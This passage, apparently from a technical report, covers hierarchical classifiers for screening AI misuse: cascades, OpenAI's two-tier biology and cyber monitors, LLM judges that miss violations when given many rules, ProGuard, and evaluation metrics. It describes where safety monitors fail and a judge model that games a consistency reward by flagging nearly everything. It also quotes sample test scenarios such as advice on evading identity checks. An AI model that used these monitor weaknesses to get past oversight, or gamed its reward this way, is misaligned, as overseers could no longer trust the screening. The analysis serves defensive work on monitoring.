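The full cascade took 0.85 hours of computing time on the two tests, compared with 2.06 hours for the larger model alone with the same components. The cascade's recall was also one or two points higher. Putting a filter in front of an unchanged model cannot raise recall, so the two versions must differ in something else, perhaps in how Li and colleagues trained the larger model. This makes the comparison weak evidence that a cascade improves detection, though it is still good evidence that one saves computing time.

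The test on new classes is encouraging for an operator that expects its rules to change. Recall on harms that were absent from training was 59.4%, compared with 27.9% for the original model. But the model had to answer with the name of the new class, so the instructions presumably listed it. A residual case fits none of the listed classes. Recognising a harm that is missing from both the training data and the instructions is a separate skill, which the guard model ProGuard is trained for.

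#### The online test

Li and colleagues then ran Hi-Guard on 10% of the platform's content for ten days. Its accuracy was 85.1% and its recall on risky content was 79.1%, both close to the results on trained classes. Its average precision was 51.1%, about eight points lower than on those classes. The share of content that needed human review fell by 56%, to 0.24%, which implies that it had been about 0.55%.

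Precision may have been lower online because harmful posts were rarer there than in the tests, where they made up 20%. When harmful posts are rarer, false alarms make up a larger share of what the system flags. The recall figure is hard to check because it depends on how many of the posts Hi-Guard cleared were harmful, and Li and colleagues don't explain how they determined this. Reducing human review also makes the taxonomy harder to revise. Moderators who see less than half as many posts as before have fewer chances to notice a harm that the rules don't yet name, unless the platform also sends them a random sample of cleared posts.

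### OpenAI's two-tier monitor

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a cascade for biological threats. The first stage is a fast classifier that detects only whether content relates to biology, whereas Hi-Guard's first stage detects whether a post is risky. If the content relates to biology, a reasoning model determines which part of a threat taxonomy the response falls into, if any, and whether the user may see it. The system checks user messages, the agent's calls to outside tools and its final output.

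The taxonomy's main categories are weaponisation, high-risk dual-use biology and low-risk dual-use biology. "Dual-use" work can serve both medicine and weapons. The high-risk category covers any meaningful help with designing, modifying, spreading or using a self-replicating biological agent. This definition describes an effect instead of listing techniques, so it can cover techniques its writers never thought of.

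Asking about topic first also helps completeness. A new kind of biological threat is still about biology, so the classifier can pass it on without having been trained on that threat. The equivalent for fraud would be a filter for anything involving money, accounts or identity documents, which would pass on fake invoices and inflated insurance claims along with many harmless questions. The reasoning model would then have to separate harm from ordinary use on its own. If it classifies a response as outside the taxonomy, the response goes to the user, so completeness at this stage depends on how broadly the designers worded the categories.

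OpenAI set the threshold of the topical classifier to catch at least 95% of biology-related content, and reported these results:

| Tier | Task | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topical classifier | Separate biology from other content | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor | Separate dangerous assistance from other biology | 83.8% | 64.7% |

About a quarter of what the topical classifier passes on isn't about biology. This uses extra computing time but doesn't block anyone, because the reasoning monitor can still clear that material.

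The recall of the whole system can't be calculated by multiplying the two figures, which would give 80%, because OpenAI measured them on different kinds of content. It tested the topical classifier on content that resembled ordinary traffic, with labels generated by a model. It tested the reasoning monitor on deliberately difficult examples labelled by biologists, including some that an earlier version had missed. The 96% is also the topical classifier's recall on biology in general. Dangerous content could be easier or harder to recognise as biology than the rest, so an operator would need to measure the classifier's recall on it separately.

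A year later, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, first released in July 2026, reported recall for both tiers together, which avoids this problem. By then the system also covered cybersecurity. The test examples were again difficult cases, some real and some synthetic.

| Area | Prompts | Model outputs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

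The overall figures are higher because the system has two chances to catch a conversation, once in the prompt and once in the output. If the prompts and outputs came from the same conversations and the misses were independent, overall recall would be 98.7% for biology and 94.9% for cybersecurity. The actual figures are lower, especially for cybersecurity, where checking both adds little to checking either one alone. Apparently the same cases are hard at both points. Assuming independence overstates the benefit of repeated checks, just as it overstated the false alarms of ten child detectors.

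For some of the GPT-5.6 models, the first tier also consists of several classifiers, some of which read the text while others read patterns in the model's internal activity as it writes. If any of them flags the content, it goes to the reasoning monitor. The same rule raised the parent's false-alarm rate to 9.6% in the example above, but false alarms do less harm here because a flag only leads to a further check.

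OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the same two tiers, along with a further check for higher-risk uses. When the classifiers that read internal activity flag that the model may be about to produce harmful content, the system immediately pauses the output while a separate check confirms or rejects the flag. The output then resumes or stops for good. Because the pause is reversible, the classifiers can use a low threshold without blocking every false alarm.

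### Stopping at the parent

When a classifier assigns a high probability to fraud but not to any one kind of fraud, it can stop at "fraud", which is still a useful answer. *Hedging Your Bets* (Deng, Krause and colleagues, 2012) gives a method for choosing how specific to be when recognising objects in images. It counts an answer as correct if it is the true leaf or one of its ancestors, so "animal" is correct but vague for a photograph of a terrier. The method looks for the most specific answers that still reach a chosen accuracy.

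Each category gets a reward for being specific, which is larger when fewer leaves lie beneath it:

reward = log₂(all leaves / leaves under the category)

The classifier then chooses the category with the highest value of

(reward + *λ*) × probability

The number *λ* controls caution. Suppose a taxonomy is a tree with 16 leaves, four of them under fraud. Each leaf has a reward of 4, fraud has a reward of 2, and the root, which covers every request, has a reward of 0. A request is 90% likely to be fraud and 50% likely to be phishing.

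| *λ* | Phishing | Fraud | Root | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0 | phishing |
| 2 | 3.0 | 3.6 | 2 | fraud |
| 20 | 12.0 | 19.8 | 20 | root |

Deng and colleagues searched for the least caution needed to reach the target accuracy on labelled data. They tested the method on image collections with 65 to more than 10,000 categories.

The last row of the table shows a danger for misuse classifiers. The root is always a correct answer, so retreating to it improves accuracy. But in a taxonomy that includes harmless requests, answering with the root means flagging nothing. An operator that demanded 99% accuracy could end up with a classifier that is rarely wrong but misses most fraud. The operator therefore also needs a target for recall on the parent label, "fraud". One way to use both targets is to set the fraud flag first, using its own low threshold, and apply the accuracy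 rule only to the choice between "fraud" and its children.

Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2024) study a simpler rule in *Hierarchical Selective Classification*. The classifier starts at the most probable leaf and climbs towards the root until it reaches a category whose probability passes a threshold. They also give a procedure for choosing the threshold from labelled examples so that accuracy meets a target with high probability. They tested their approach on more than a thousand image classifiers.

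With a threshold of 0.8, the climbing rule might treat four fraud requests like this:

| Request | Fraud | Most probable child | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing e-mail | 0.97 | phishing, 0.92 | phishing |
| Fake invoice | 0.90 | phishing, 0.45 | fraud |
| Fake invoice that resembles phishing | 0.95 | phishing, 0.85 | phishing |
| Appeal for a fake charity | 0.70 | investment fraud, 0.30 | root |

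Stopping early gives the ordinary fake invoice the correct label. It doesn't help when the model gives a high score to the wrong child label, as with the invoice that resembles phishing, though the parent label is still right. The fake charity gets no flag because one threshold applies to every level. If the operator accepted a fraud score of 0.5, the classifier would stop at "fraud" for the charity too.

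A guarantee of accuracy also holds only for requests that resemble the labelled examples. Accuracy can fall below the guaranteed level if those examples contain no residual cases, meaning requests that fit none of the listed children, or if users invent a new scheme after the operator has set the threshold. The operator would then have to set the threshold again using recent requests, including some residual cases.

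An answer of "fraud" also doesn't show why the model stopped there. It may have given all the child categories low scores, or given two of them similar scores. The method in *Hierarchical Conformal Classification* (2025), by den Hengst and colleagues, preserves more of this information by returning a set of categories, possibly from different levels, that contains the right one with a chosen probability. For an ambiguous e-mail, the set might be "phishing or identity theft", which is more informative to a reviewer than "fraud".

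Hi-Guard could stop early with a small change to its answer format. If the model could end a path after any level, and each missing level scored 0, the existing reward would be 0.75 for three correct levels and no fourth. Adding the fourth level, the behaviour, would bring the reward to 1 if it was right and −1.25 if it was a wrong sibling, so adding it would improve the expected reward only if the model was at least 89% sure. When no behaviour category describes an act of cruelty to an animal, the platform's annotators could then end the correct path at "Animal Harm", which would give the model a correct answer to learn.

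## Language models that read the taxonomy as text

Hi-Guard is trained to read a platform's rules and answer with a path through the taxonomy, but a general-purpose language model can attempt the same task without further training. The operator puts the category names and definitions in a prompt, adds the user's request and asks which category applies. The operator can then add a category such as "invoice fraud" by writing one new line of text. Some guard models, such as SingGuard, let the operator replace the whole policy.

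The wording of a definition matters, as with OpenAI's biology taxonomy. A fake invoice counts as fraud if fraud is defined as deceiving someone for gain, but not if it is defined as phishing, investment fraud and identity theft.

This flexibility is expensive. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) compares small trained classifiers with prompted language models at sorting encyclopedia entries into a fixed list of topics. The trained classifiers cost $7 to $11 per million requests. The language models cost $463 to $2,702 and were no more accurate than the best trained classifier. An operator with heavy traffic would therefore use a prompted model mainly as the second stage of a cascade or to label training data.

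### Three ways to ask

A language model can be prompted for the leaf (the most specific category), the whole path, or one level at a time. *Hierarchical Text Classification Using Black Box Large Language Models* (Yoshimura and Kashima, 2025) compares all three using GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The leaf prompt lists only the leaf categories, and a program looks up the ancestors of the answer. The path prompt lists every full path, such as "fraud > phishing". The level-by-level prompt lists the top categories first, then the children of the one the model chose.

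They tested the prompts on 1,800 scientific abstracts, with 7 fields and 136 narrower topics, and on 1,800 Amazon reviews, with three levels of 6, 62 and 309 product categories. Each prompt contained 0 to 20 solved examples. The table gives accuracy in percent and the average number of input tokens per text (tokens are the word fragments that providers bill for).

| Texts and prompt | Top level, no examples | Leaf, no examples | Tokens, no examples | Top level, 20 examples | Leaf, 20 examples | Tokens, 20 examples |
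|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts, leaf | 67.7 | 39.3 | 833 | 71.0 | 43.4 | 6,327 |
| Abstracts, path | 62.7 | 40.1 | 1,249 | 68.4 | 41.6 | 6,822 |
| Abstracts, level by level | 61.6 | 40.5 | 784 | 65.4 | 43.7 | 11,755 |
| Reviews, leaf | 63.7 | 25.7 | 1,337 | 70.9 | 39.2 | 3,425 |
| Reviews, path | 81.7 | 49.1 | 3,354 | 85.4 | 53.2 | 5,575 |
| Reviews, level by level | 84.7 | 43.6 | 511 | 82.8 | 49.0 | 6,473 |

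On the abstracts, the three prompts were about equally good at finding the leaf, and the leaf prompt was best at the top level. On the reviews, the leaf prompt was much worse at both levels, possibly because some leaf names are unclear without their parents. In a harm taxonomy, "impersonation" could belong to fraud or to harassment, and a list of leaf names alone doesn't show which the designers meant.

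Without examples, the level-by-level prompt uses the fewest tokens, because each question lists only one set of sibling labels. With 20 examples it uses the most, because it repeats them at every step. The results on the reviews are encouraging for an operator that acts mainly on the broad label, because the level-by-level prompt without examples had the best top-level accuracy and used less than a sixth of the path prompt's tokens.

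Yoshimura and Kashima also trained an older kind of classifier on 1,250 examples from each collection. It reached 82.6% at the top level on the abstracts, well ahead of every prompt. On the reviews it found only 37.7% of the leaves, probably because it had only about four examples for each of the 309 leaves. Prompting is therefore most useful where a taxonomy has many narrow categories and few labelled examples, which is usually the case for new harms.

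#### Wrong turns and inconsistent answers

Other comparisons had mixed results on whether classifying level by level helps. Shahi and Hummel (2026), in *Automating Categorization of Scientific Texts with In-Context Learning and Prompt-Chaining*, found that prompting level by level was more accurate than a single prompt on a three-level taxonomy of research fields, although accuracy at the finest level was only about 50%. In *Follow My Lead* (2025), which sorts logical fallacies, three language models scored 42% to 44% with an ordinary prompt and 25% to 26% with a three-level one. Most of the errors occurred at the second level. The models could revise an earlier choice but seldom did, and instead picked a third-level category that fitted the mistake.

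Asking about each level in a separate question causes a different problem. *Learning Consistent Taxonomic Classification through Hierarchical Reasoning* (Li, Zheng and Ling, 2026) reports results for GPT-4o on photographs of animals, with four possible answers to each question. The model chose the right species 63.8% of the time but got every level right only 43.0% of the time. It often recognised the species and still gave the wrong family or order. A program that looked up the ancestors of each species would have raised the second figure to 63.8%. Operators should likewise add ancestors in code instead of asking the model for them.

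In the same paper, researchers fine-tuned a model only on plants to list every level from the top before answering. The share of animal images for which it got every level right fell from 19.9% to 4.3%, because it had learned to start each list with the plant kingdom. A guard model fine-tuned only on fraud could classify other harms as fraud for the same reason.

#### Leaving room for residual cases

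Yoshimura and Kashima's prompts require the model to select exactly one label from the list. That is reasonable for reviews that all have a leaf, but it leaves no correct answer for a fake invoice. The leaf prompt needs an extra leaf, "other specified fraud". The path prompt can list "fraud" by itself as a complete path. The level-by-level prompt can include "none of these" in its second question, as long as the program keeps the fraud label from the first.

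The level-by-level prompt is the easiest to adapt because the model chooses "fraud" before it sees any subcategories. But the first question still lists fraud alongside every other broad harm, and the others in a prompt can change how a model judges the category being tested.

### Fifty-seven rules, together and one at a time

Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, measured this effect with rules instead of harm categories. They used a simplified list of 57 rules from the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave, including safety rules such as "Do not encourage self-harm" and style rules such as "Be warm". The test had 500 scenarios, each consisting of a user's prompt and an AI response, drawn from real conversations and from collections meant to expose unusual or disputed behaviour.

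Liao and colleagues used six language models as judges: Olmo-3-32B, Gemma-4-31B, GPT-OSS-120B, Muse-Glimmer-30B, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. Each judge assessed every scenario against all 57 rules in one prompt, and then against each rule in a separate prompt. Verdicts were "yes" (a violation), "unsure" or "no", scored as 1, ½ and 0. They repeated every call five times.

If breaking one rule breaks the set, the two procedures should agree:

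verdict on the whole set = max(verdict on rule 1, verdict on rule 2, …, verdict on rule 57)

A judgment counts as inconsistent when the two sides differ. Judges were inconsistent on roughly 10% to 30% of scenarios with two randomly chosen rules and on 40% to 80% with all 57.

In most of the disagreements, a judge found a violation when it saw a rule alone but not when it saw the rule among the others. Depending on the judge, verdicts shifted significantly on 37 to 45 of the 57 rules, nearly always in this direction. In one scenario, a parent asks whether melatonin is safe for a 10-year-old, and the AI gives a dose and recommends trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this broke the rule against regulated advice when it saw only that rule, but found no violation of any rule when it saw the full list.

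In another scenario, closer to fraud, a developer asks how to build an anonymous lending app while avoiding securities regulations and identity checks, and the AI explains how, with many warnings. Gemma-4-31B reasoned that the warnings didn't change the instructions' purpose when it was given only the rule against facilitating illicit behaviour, but it treated them as a reason to clear the response when it was given all the rules.

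#### Consistent within one answer

In one version of the test, the judges had to write a verdict on every rule before giving the overall one. The overall verdict almost always matched the maximum of the verdicts in the same answer, so the judges weren't simply bad at combining verdicts. Their verdicts on the individual rules had changed.

A check for hierarchy violations would therefore find almost nothing wrong with these answers. If a judge marks both phishing and fraud "no" in the same response, the labels are consistent, even if the judge would have marked phishing "yes" when asked about it alone.

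*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes the same effect in the grading of AI answers against checklists. On medical conversations, the model Qwen3-32B gave 89% of checklist items the same verdict whether it judged them together or one at a time, but all the verdicts on a checklist matched only 36% of the time. Repeating the same prompt gave the same verdicts at least 98% of the time, so chance explains little of the difference. Reordering the items alone sometimes reversed a verdict.

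### What reduced the disagreement

#### Changing the prompt

Liao and colleagues tried three prompts. The plain prompt asks only whether the response breaks any rule. Given this prompt, some judges checked only the rules that looked most relevant, and others focused on one rule and skipped the rest. The second prompt tells the judge to consider every rule before answering, and the third requires a written verdict on each rule. The table gives the share of scenarios with inconsistent judgments.

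| Judge | Plain prompt | Told to consider each rule | Must write each verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-32B | 75.1% | 72.4% | 65.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 72.0% | 66.3% | 72.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 62.8% | 51.2% | 47.2% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 44.2% | 38.2% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.6% | 41.2% | 40.0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 58.6% | 58.4% | 61.5% |

Requiring written verdicts lowered the inconsistency rate for three judges, raised it for two and left it unchanged for Gemma. Telling the judge to consider each rule never raised the rate and lowered it significantly for three of the six judges. But even the best combination left 38% of scenarios inconsistent.

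#### Training the judge

Training had a larger effect. Liao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward Gemma when its verdict on the whole set of rules matched the maximum of its earlier verdicts on the individual rules. On new scenarios, inconsistency fell from 70.9% to 37.5%. Training changed 36.4% of the verdicts on the whole set but only 3.7% of those on individual rules, and the model's reasoning became longer.

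The same training also reduced inconsistency in a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, but afterwards the model almost always answered that the response broke the rules. That is an easy way to get the reward if at least one of 57 separate verdicts is usually "yes". A misuse classifier that behaved this way would be useless because it would flag nearly everything.

#### Rewriting the rules

The last approach edits the rules rather than the judge. RuleForge, an automated system, uses one model to write scenarios on which judges are likely to disagree and another to revise the rules to remove the ambiguity. With the two best revised lists, judgments became consistent on 17.8% and 21.4% of scenarios and newly inconsistent on 4.0%.

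Both revised lists have new rules about which rules take precedence. One list puts the user's explicit instructions ahead of the safety and legal rules when they conflict. An operator screening for misuse would want the opposite order, since the user's instructions are often the problem. Liao and colleagues say that people should check every revised list and decide the order of precedence themselves. The result also shows that a list can become more consistent by excusing violations.

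The original Model Spec ranks its rules in five levels of authority. When the prompt included those levels, inconsistency fell for three judges, rose for two and didn't change significantly for Olmo. Liao and colleagues then counted a missed violation as inconsistent only if it concerned one of the 20 top-ranked rules. Every judge was still inconsistent on at least 20% of scenarios.

### From a set of rules to a parent category

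In this experiment, the whole set of rules is like a parent category and each rule is like a child. C-HMCNN's final layer uses the same formula to give a parent the highest score among itself and its descendants. A model given a list of all the kinds of fraud and asked for one overall verdict may similarly miss phishing that it would recognise if asked about phishing alone.

A set of rules has no residual cases, however, because a response can't break the set without breaking one of its rules. A request can be fraud without being any listed kind of fraud, so the equation becomes an inequality:

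verdict on fraud ≥ max(verdict on phishing, verdict on investment fraud, verdict on identity theft)

A fake invoice is fraud but fits none of the fraud subcategories, so the right answer is "yes" for fraud and "no" for every child. An operator who trained a model to satisfy the original equation would teach it to clear content that belongs to a parent category but to none of its children.

The levels of authority in the Model Spec are also a different kind of hierarchy. They determine which rule prevails in a conflict, whereas a harm category such as phishing never conflicts with its parent, fraud, because every phishing request is fraud.

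#### Which verdict is right?

Liao and colleagues measure disagreement, not accuracy, and the separate verdicts aren't ground truth. Some leniency is justified because rules can conflict. A judge that sees only "Be concise and conversational" may flag a long answer that would be acceptable if the judge also considered "Be thorough but efficient".

Separate verdicts also produce more false alarms as the list of rules grows, just as a parent's false alarms add up across its children. If each rule independently flags 1% of harmless responses, the maximum of their verdicts is wrong for 2% of harmless responses with two rules and 44% with 57. Inconsistency would therefore rise steeply with the number of rules even if the joint verdict were always right. Liao and colleagues repeated each call and took the median verdict, which rules out random variation but not a judge that wrongly flags the same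 response every time.

*RubricEval* (2026) offers some evidence that separate verdicts are nonetheless more accurate. It asks AI judges whether responses meet individual criteria and compares their verdicts with reference labels. The scores are balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on met criteria and the accuracy on unmet criteria. All the judges explained their reasoning before giving a verdict.

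| Judge | All criteria in one call | One call per criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 69.9% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 70.4% | 82.2% |

The reference labels came from a panel of other language models, which settled disputed cases by considering each criterion separately. This may have biased the comparison towards separate judging, but two human annotators agreed with 85% of a sample of the labels, and the gap between the methods is large. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also uses separate judgments for its main results, citing the halo effect, in which a rater's general impression of something influences their ratings of its particular qualities.

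Making a separate call for every category would be too expensive for a large taxonomy. An operator could instead make one call for each broad category, including its definition, and ask about its children only when the answer is "yes" or "unsure". In the fraud example, the model would then decide whether a request is fraud without the harassment, weapons and drugs categories in the prompt. The operator should test these calls on harmless requests too.

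### Forced fitting

A language model given a list of categories tends to choose one even when none fits and the prompt allows "none" as an answer. The effect of this forced fitting on completeness depends on which categories the misfiled cases end up in.

Take a model that flags 72 of the 80 listed fraud requests as fraud, and suppose it handles the 20 residual cases as follows:

| Label given to the residual case | Cases | Flagged as fraud | Flagged as harmful |
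|---|---|---|---|
| A listed kind of fraud | 11 | yes | yes |
| A category outside fraud, such as misinformation | 5 | no | yes |
| Safe | 4 | no | no |

Fraud recall is 83%, and the model flags 88% of the requests as some kind of harm. The 11 cases in the first row have the wrong child label but the right parent, so forced fitting preserves the coarse label. A fake invoice filed under phishing still reaches the fraud reviewers, although it inflates the phishing count. The five cases in the second row are more serious errors because the parent is wrong too. If an appeal for a fake charity is labeled misinformation, it may be blocked, but fraud reviewers won't see it and the fraud total will be too low.

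Removing forced fitting can therefore lower fraud recall. If the model learned to label the 11 invoices and similar cases "unlisted harm", it would apply the taxonomy more accurately, but fraud recall would fall to 72%. The model needs to be able to answer "an unlisted kind of fraud" as well as "a harm that no broad category covers".

### Training a model to recognise unlisted harms

In *ProGuard*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained guard models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters to report when a harm is missing from the list in the prompt. Their training set has about 87,000 texts, images and combinations of the two, with labels from a taxonomy of 11 broad categories and 28 subcategories.

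The prompt contains a different version of the taxonomy for each training example, sometimes with only the broad categories and sometimes with both levels. The category codes are shuffled, so the model has to read the descriptions instead of memorising that, say, C6 means financial crime. Categories are also removed at random. If the one that fits the content is missing, the model should label the content unsafe, state that no listed category fits, and give the harm a new name.

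For a harmful request, the model earns 1 point for calling it unsafe and half a point for correctly deciding whether the request's category is on the list. It can earn another half point for choosing the right category or, if the category is missing, for suggesting a suitable name. A program scores the name by how close its meaning is to synonyms that the researchers wrote for each category.

This training teaches the model to give two separate negative answers, "safe" and "unsafe, but not on the list", both of which the second stage of a cascade needs. It also turns any labelled example into a residual case, so a developer can practise on known harms without inventing new ones.

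#### Results with half the categories missing

Yu and colleagues then removed half the categories at random from seven test sets and gave the models unsafe content. The table shows the models' F1 scores, out of 100, for deciding whether the right category was still on the list.

| Test set | ProGuard-7B | ProGuard-3B | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 (text) | 63.6 | 55.4 | 35.7 | 31.8 |
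| OpenAI moderation (text) | 67.9 | 39.2 | 33.9 | 27.5 |
| ProGuard's own text | 56.9 | 48.3 | 31.7 | 17.1 |
| BeaverTails-V (text with images) | 63.1 | 45.9 | 51.1 | 43.2 |
| ProGuard's own text with images | 60.3 | 50.2 | 43.0 | 30.4 |
| LlavaGuard (images) | 66.9 | 53.2 | 57.1 | 19.4 |
| ProGuard's own images | 57.6 | 53.6 | 48.4 | 15.0 |

ProGuard-7B had the best score on every test. Yu and colleagues attribute the low scores of the two general-purpose models to forced fitting. But when the taxonomy was complete, those models separated safe from unsafe text prompts about as well as ProGuard-7B did. The average F1 scores were 89.8 for Gemini, 91.0 for GPT-4o mini and 90.0 for ProGuard-7B. A model that is good at recognising harm can still be poor at recognising that its taxonomy is incomplete.

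ProGuard's advantage is less impressive in absolute terms. ProGuard-7B's F1 scores ranged from 57 to 68. If half the test items belong to removed categories, a model that always answers "unlisted" scores 67, with 50% precision and 100% recall. The share of unlisted items won't be exactly half in every test set. Still, an operator would want to see precision and recall separately before trusting an "unlisted" answer.

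The scores may also be too harsh where categories overlap. ProGuard's taxonomy has "fraud and scams" under malicious deception and "financial fraud" under financial crime. If the test removes "financial fraud", classifying an investment scam as "fraud and scams" is sensible but counts as an error. Such errors matter less to an operator that treats both categories as fraud, which is a reason to check which wrong answers a model gives as well as how many.

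Every item in this test is unsafe, so the F1 scores don't show how often removing a category makes a model call harmful content safe, which would be the most damaging mistake in misuse screening. Stronger models have since replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini, and they may force fewer items into categories that don't fit. An operator can repeat the test on its current model by deleting categories from the prompt and counting how many of the affected requests the model labels as another kind of fraud, a category outside fraud, "unlisted" or "safe".

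#### Names for new harms

Naming a missing category was harder than noticing that it was missing. On a scale of 0 to 100, ProGuard-7B's names averaged between 6 and 33, depending on the test set. Gemini 2.5 Flash's averaged between 4 and 36, and GPT-4o mini's never averaged above 9. The scoring is strict, because a name gets 0 unless it is fairly close to one of the synonyms, but its ranking of names agreed with human judgment more than 80% of the time.

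An invented name can still help a reviewer group similar requests, as an annotator's free-text note does. But ProGuard outputs either a code from the list or a new name, and a new name has no parent, so the program should store the new name beside the fraud label rather than replace the label with it.

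## Measuring errors in a label hierarchy

Suppose a classifier finds 38 of 40 phishing requests, 27 of 30 requests for investment fraud and 2 of 10 for identity theft. Its recall is either 84% or 68%, depending on how the developer averages. A micro average pools the counts from all categories, while a macro average takes the mean of each category's own figure:

micro recall = (38 + 27 + 2) / (40 + 30 + 10) = 84%

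macro recall = (95% + 90% + 20%) / 3 = 68%

Developers average precision and F1 in the same two ways. F1 is 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*), where *P* is precision and *R* is recall.

The micro average mostly reflects common categories, so the missed identity thefts barely lower it. In a hierarchy it also gives extra weight to broad categories, because every phishing request carries the fraud label too. The macro average counts each category once, so narrow categories get most of the weight because there are more of them. CatQA has 11 broad categories and 55 narrow ones, so a classifier that stopped assigning one broad label but still assigned the narrow labels beneath it would lose at most 1.5 points of macro recall.

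Macro precision can also be misleading when a classifier never uses some categories. Lanus, Wolodkin and Freeman (2025), in *Hierarchical Scoring for Machine Learning Classifier Error Impact Evaluation*, tested an invented model that was wrong every time and predicted only three of the 11 categories. Precision for the other eight was zero divided by zero, which they counted as 1. The model's macro precision was therefore 0.73.

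A high average score can hide weakness in a residual category, which holds harms the taxonomy doesn't list separately. In *Calling the Bluff* (2026), a paper on detecting harmful chat messages, a compact model had a macro F1 of about 0.93 and larger models reached about 0.95. Most of the improvement came from two categories, violence and the residual category "other illegal".

### Recall at each level

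Recall at a level is the number of correct labels at that level divided by the number of true labels there. All hundred fraud requests have the fraud label at the top level, and 80 of them also have a subcategory label at the second. The other 20, the residual cases, have no second-level label, so they don't affect recall at that level, and top-level recall combines them with the 80 listed cases. Recall on residual cases, the share of them that get the fraud label, must therefore be reported separately.

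Levels should be counted from the top. *CoPHE* (Falis, Dong and colleagues, 2021), a paper on evaluating medical coding, points out that counting from the bottom fails when some branches are longer than others. In ICD-9, an older edition of the International Classification of Diseases, code 364 is the parent of the leaf 364.3 but the grandparent of the leaf 364.11, so counting from the bottom would place it on two different levels.

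*Constraint-Aware Hierarchical Search for Regulation-Driven Fine-Grained Classification* (2026) reports accuracy at each level because accuracy on the final label doesn't show at which level the classifier first went wrong. If a classifier files one phishing request under investment fraud and another under drugs, both final labels are wrong, but the first request still reaches the fraud reviewers. Li and colleagues used a stricter measure for animal photographs, which counts a classification as correct only if every level is right. Under that measure, both phishing requests would score zero, as would a third that the classifier marked safe.

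### Hierarchical precision, recall and F1

Hierarchical F1 gives partial credit for choosing the right branch. The first step is to add all missing ancestors to the predicted labels and to the true labels. If *P* is the resulting set of predicted labels and *T* the set of true labels, then

hierarchical precision = labels in both *P* and *T* / labels in *P*

hierarchical recall = labels in both *P* and *T* / labels in *T*

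Hierarchical F1 combines the two with the usual formula. Here are the scores of four predictions for a phishing request, whose true labels are "fraud" and "phishing":

| Predicted labels | After adding ancestors | Precision | Recall | Hierarchical F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fraud, investment fraud | unchanged | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| fraud | unchanged | 1 | 1/2 | 0.67 |
| drugs | unchanged | 0 | 0 | 0 |
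| phishing | fraud, phishing | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

These calculations leave out the root. If they included it, every prediction would share at least one label with the truth, and "drugs" would score 0.40.

Marking the request safe would also score 0, even though a filter that blocks every kind of harm would stop a request labelled "drugs" and let through one labelled "safe". With micro averaging, "safe" lowers the score less than "drugs" does, because it adds no wrong labels to the pooled count. Lanus and colleagues faced a similar problem with objects that an image model fails to detect. In one version of their scoring, a missed object gets a lower score than any misclassified one.

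#### The hidden violation

The last row of the table shows a hierarchy violation that receives a perfect score. In an earlier example, 12 of the 72 requests with a correct child label had no fraud label. Hierarchical F1 gives full credit for all 12, but a filter that acts on the fraud label would miss them all. The score is accurate only if the deployed system also adds missing parents before it acts.

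*Constrained Sequence-to-Tree Generation for Hierarchical Text Classification* (Yu, Shen and colleagues, 2022) proposes a path-constrained F1 that counts a label as correct only if the classifier also predicted all its ancestors. If the correct labels are "fraud" and its child "phishing", and the classifier predicts only "phishing", the path-constrained F1 is 0, the ordinary F1 is 0.67 and the hierarchical F1 is 1.

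Yu and colleagues also tried adding the missing ancestors to the output of an existing text classifier. This lowered its ordinary micro F1 from 86.3 to 85.4 on news articles, from 86.7 to 85.9 on scientific abstracts and from 78.9 to 77.6 on book blurbs. They explain that many of the child labels predicted without their parents were unreliable, so adding the parents introduced more errors. Hierarchical F1 is defined as the ordinary F1 after this repair. It can therefore be lower than the ordinary score and still not show how often the original labels broke the hierarchy.

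Plaud and colleagues left path-constrained scores out of their main results because these hardly changed the ranking of models. That is reasonable for choosing between models, but an operator also needs to know how often its own filter will fail. A violation rate like the one reported for HCAL measures this directly. The rate is more useful as a share of requests with a child label than as a share of all traffic, because twelve violations are 17% of the 72 requests with a child label but only 0.012% of 100,000 requests in ordinary traffic.

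Moon, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Clinically-Grounded Hierarchical Classification for Consistent Chest X-ray Interpretation*, report consistency alongside accuracy at three levels. Their consistency formula requires every possible location of a finding to score at least as high as the finding. An ordinary network was 91.5% accurate on broad regions of the body, but its scores were in the right order for only 70.2% of images. Their model reached 91.6% accuracy and 74.3% consistency. The formula seems too strict for pneumonia, which may affect only one lung, but it would suit identity theft, which always belongs to both fraud and privacy.

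### When hierarchical and ordinary F1 are equal

Plaud and colleagues prove that hierarchical F1 equals ordinary F1 if every prediction is consistent. A consistent prediction already includes every ancestor of its labels, so adding the ancestors changes nothing. The labels shared by *P* and *T* are then the true positives, the labels in *P* are the true and false positives, and the labels in *T* are the true positives and false negatives. Hierarchical precision and recall are therefore the same as ordinary precision and recall.

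The result holds for micro averages and for scores calculated per item and then averaged, provided the ordinary F1 includes the labels at every level. A developer whose system guarantees consistent labels gains nothing by also reporting hierarchical F1, but an ordinary F1 calculated only on leaf labels is a different figure.

#### Why 0.5 may be the wrong threshold

Plaud and colleagues also give an example in which a threshold of 0.5 doesn't produce the best hierarchical F1. Applied to fraud, it involves a request that has a 35% chance of being phishing, 20% of being investment fraud, 20% of being identity theft and 25% of being some other harm. Treat fraud as the only parent of all three. The fraud score is then 0.75, and a threshold of 0.5 assigns only the fraud label. The expected score is

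0.75 × 0.67 = 0.50

Adding "phishing" raises it to

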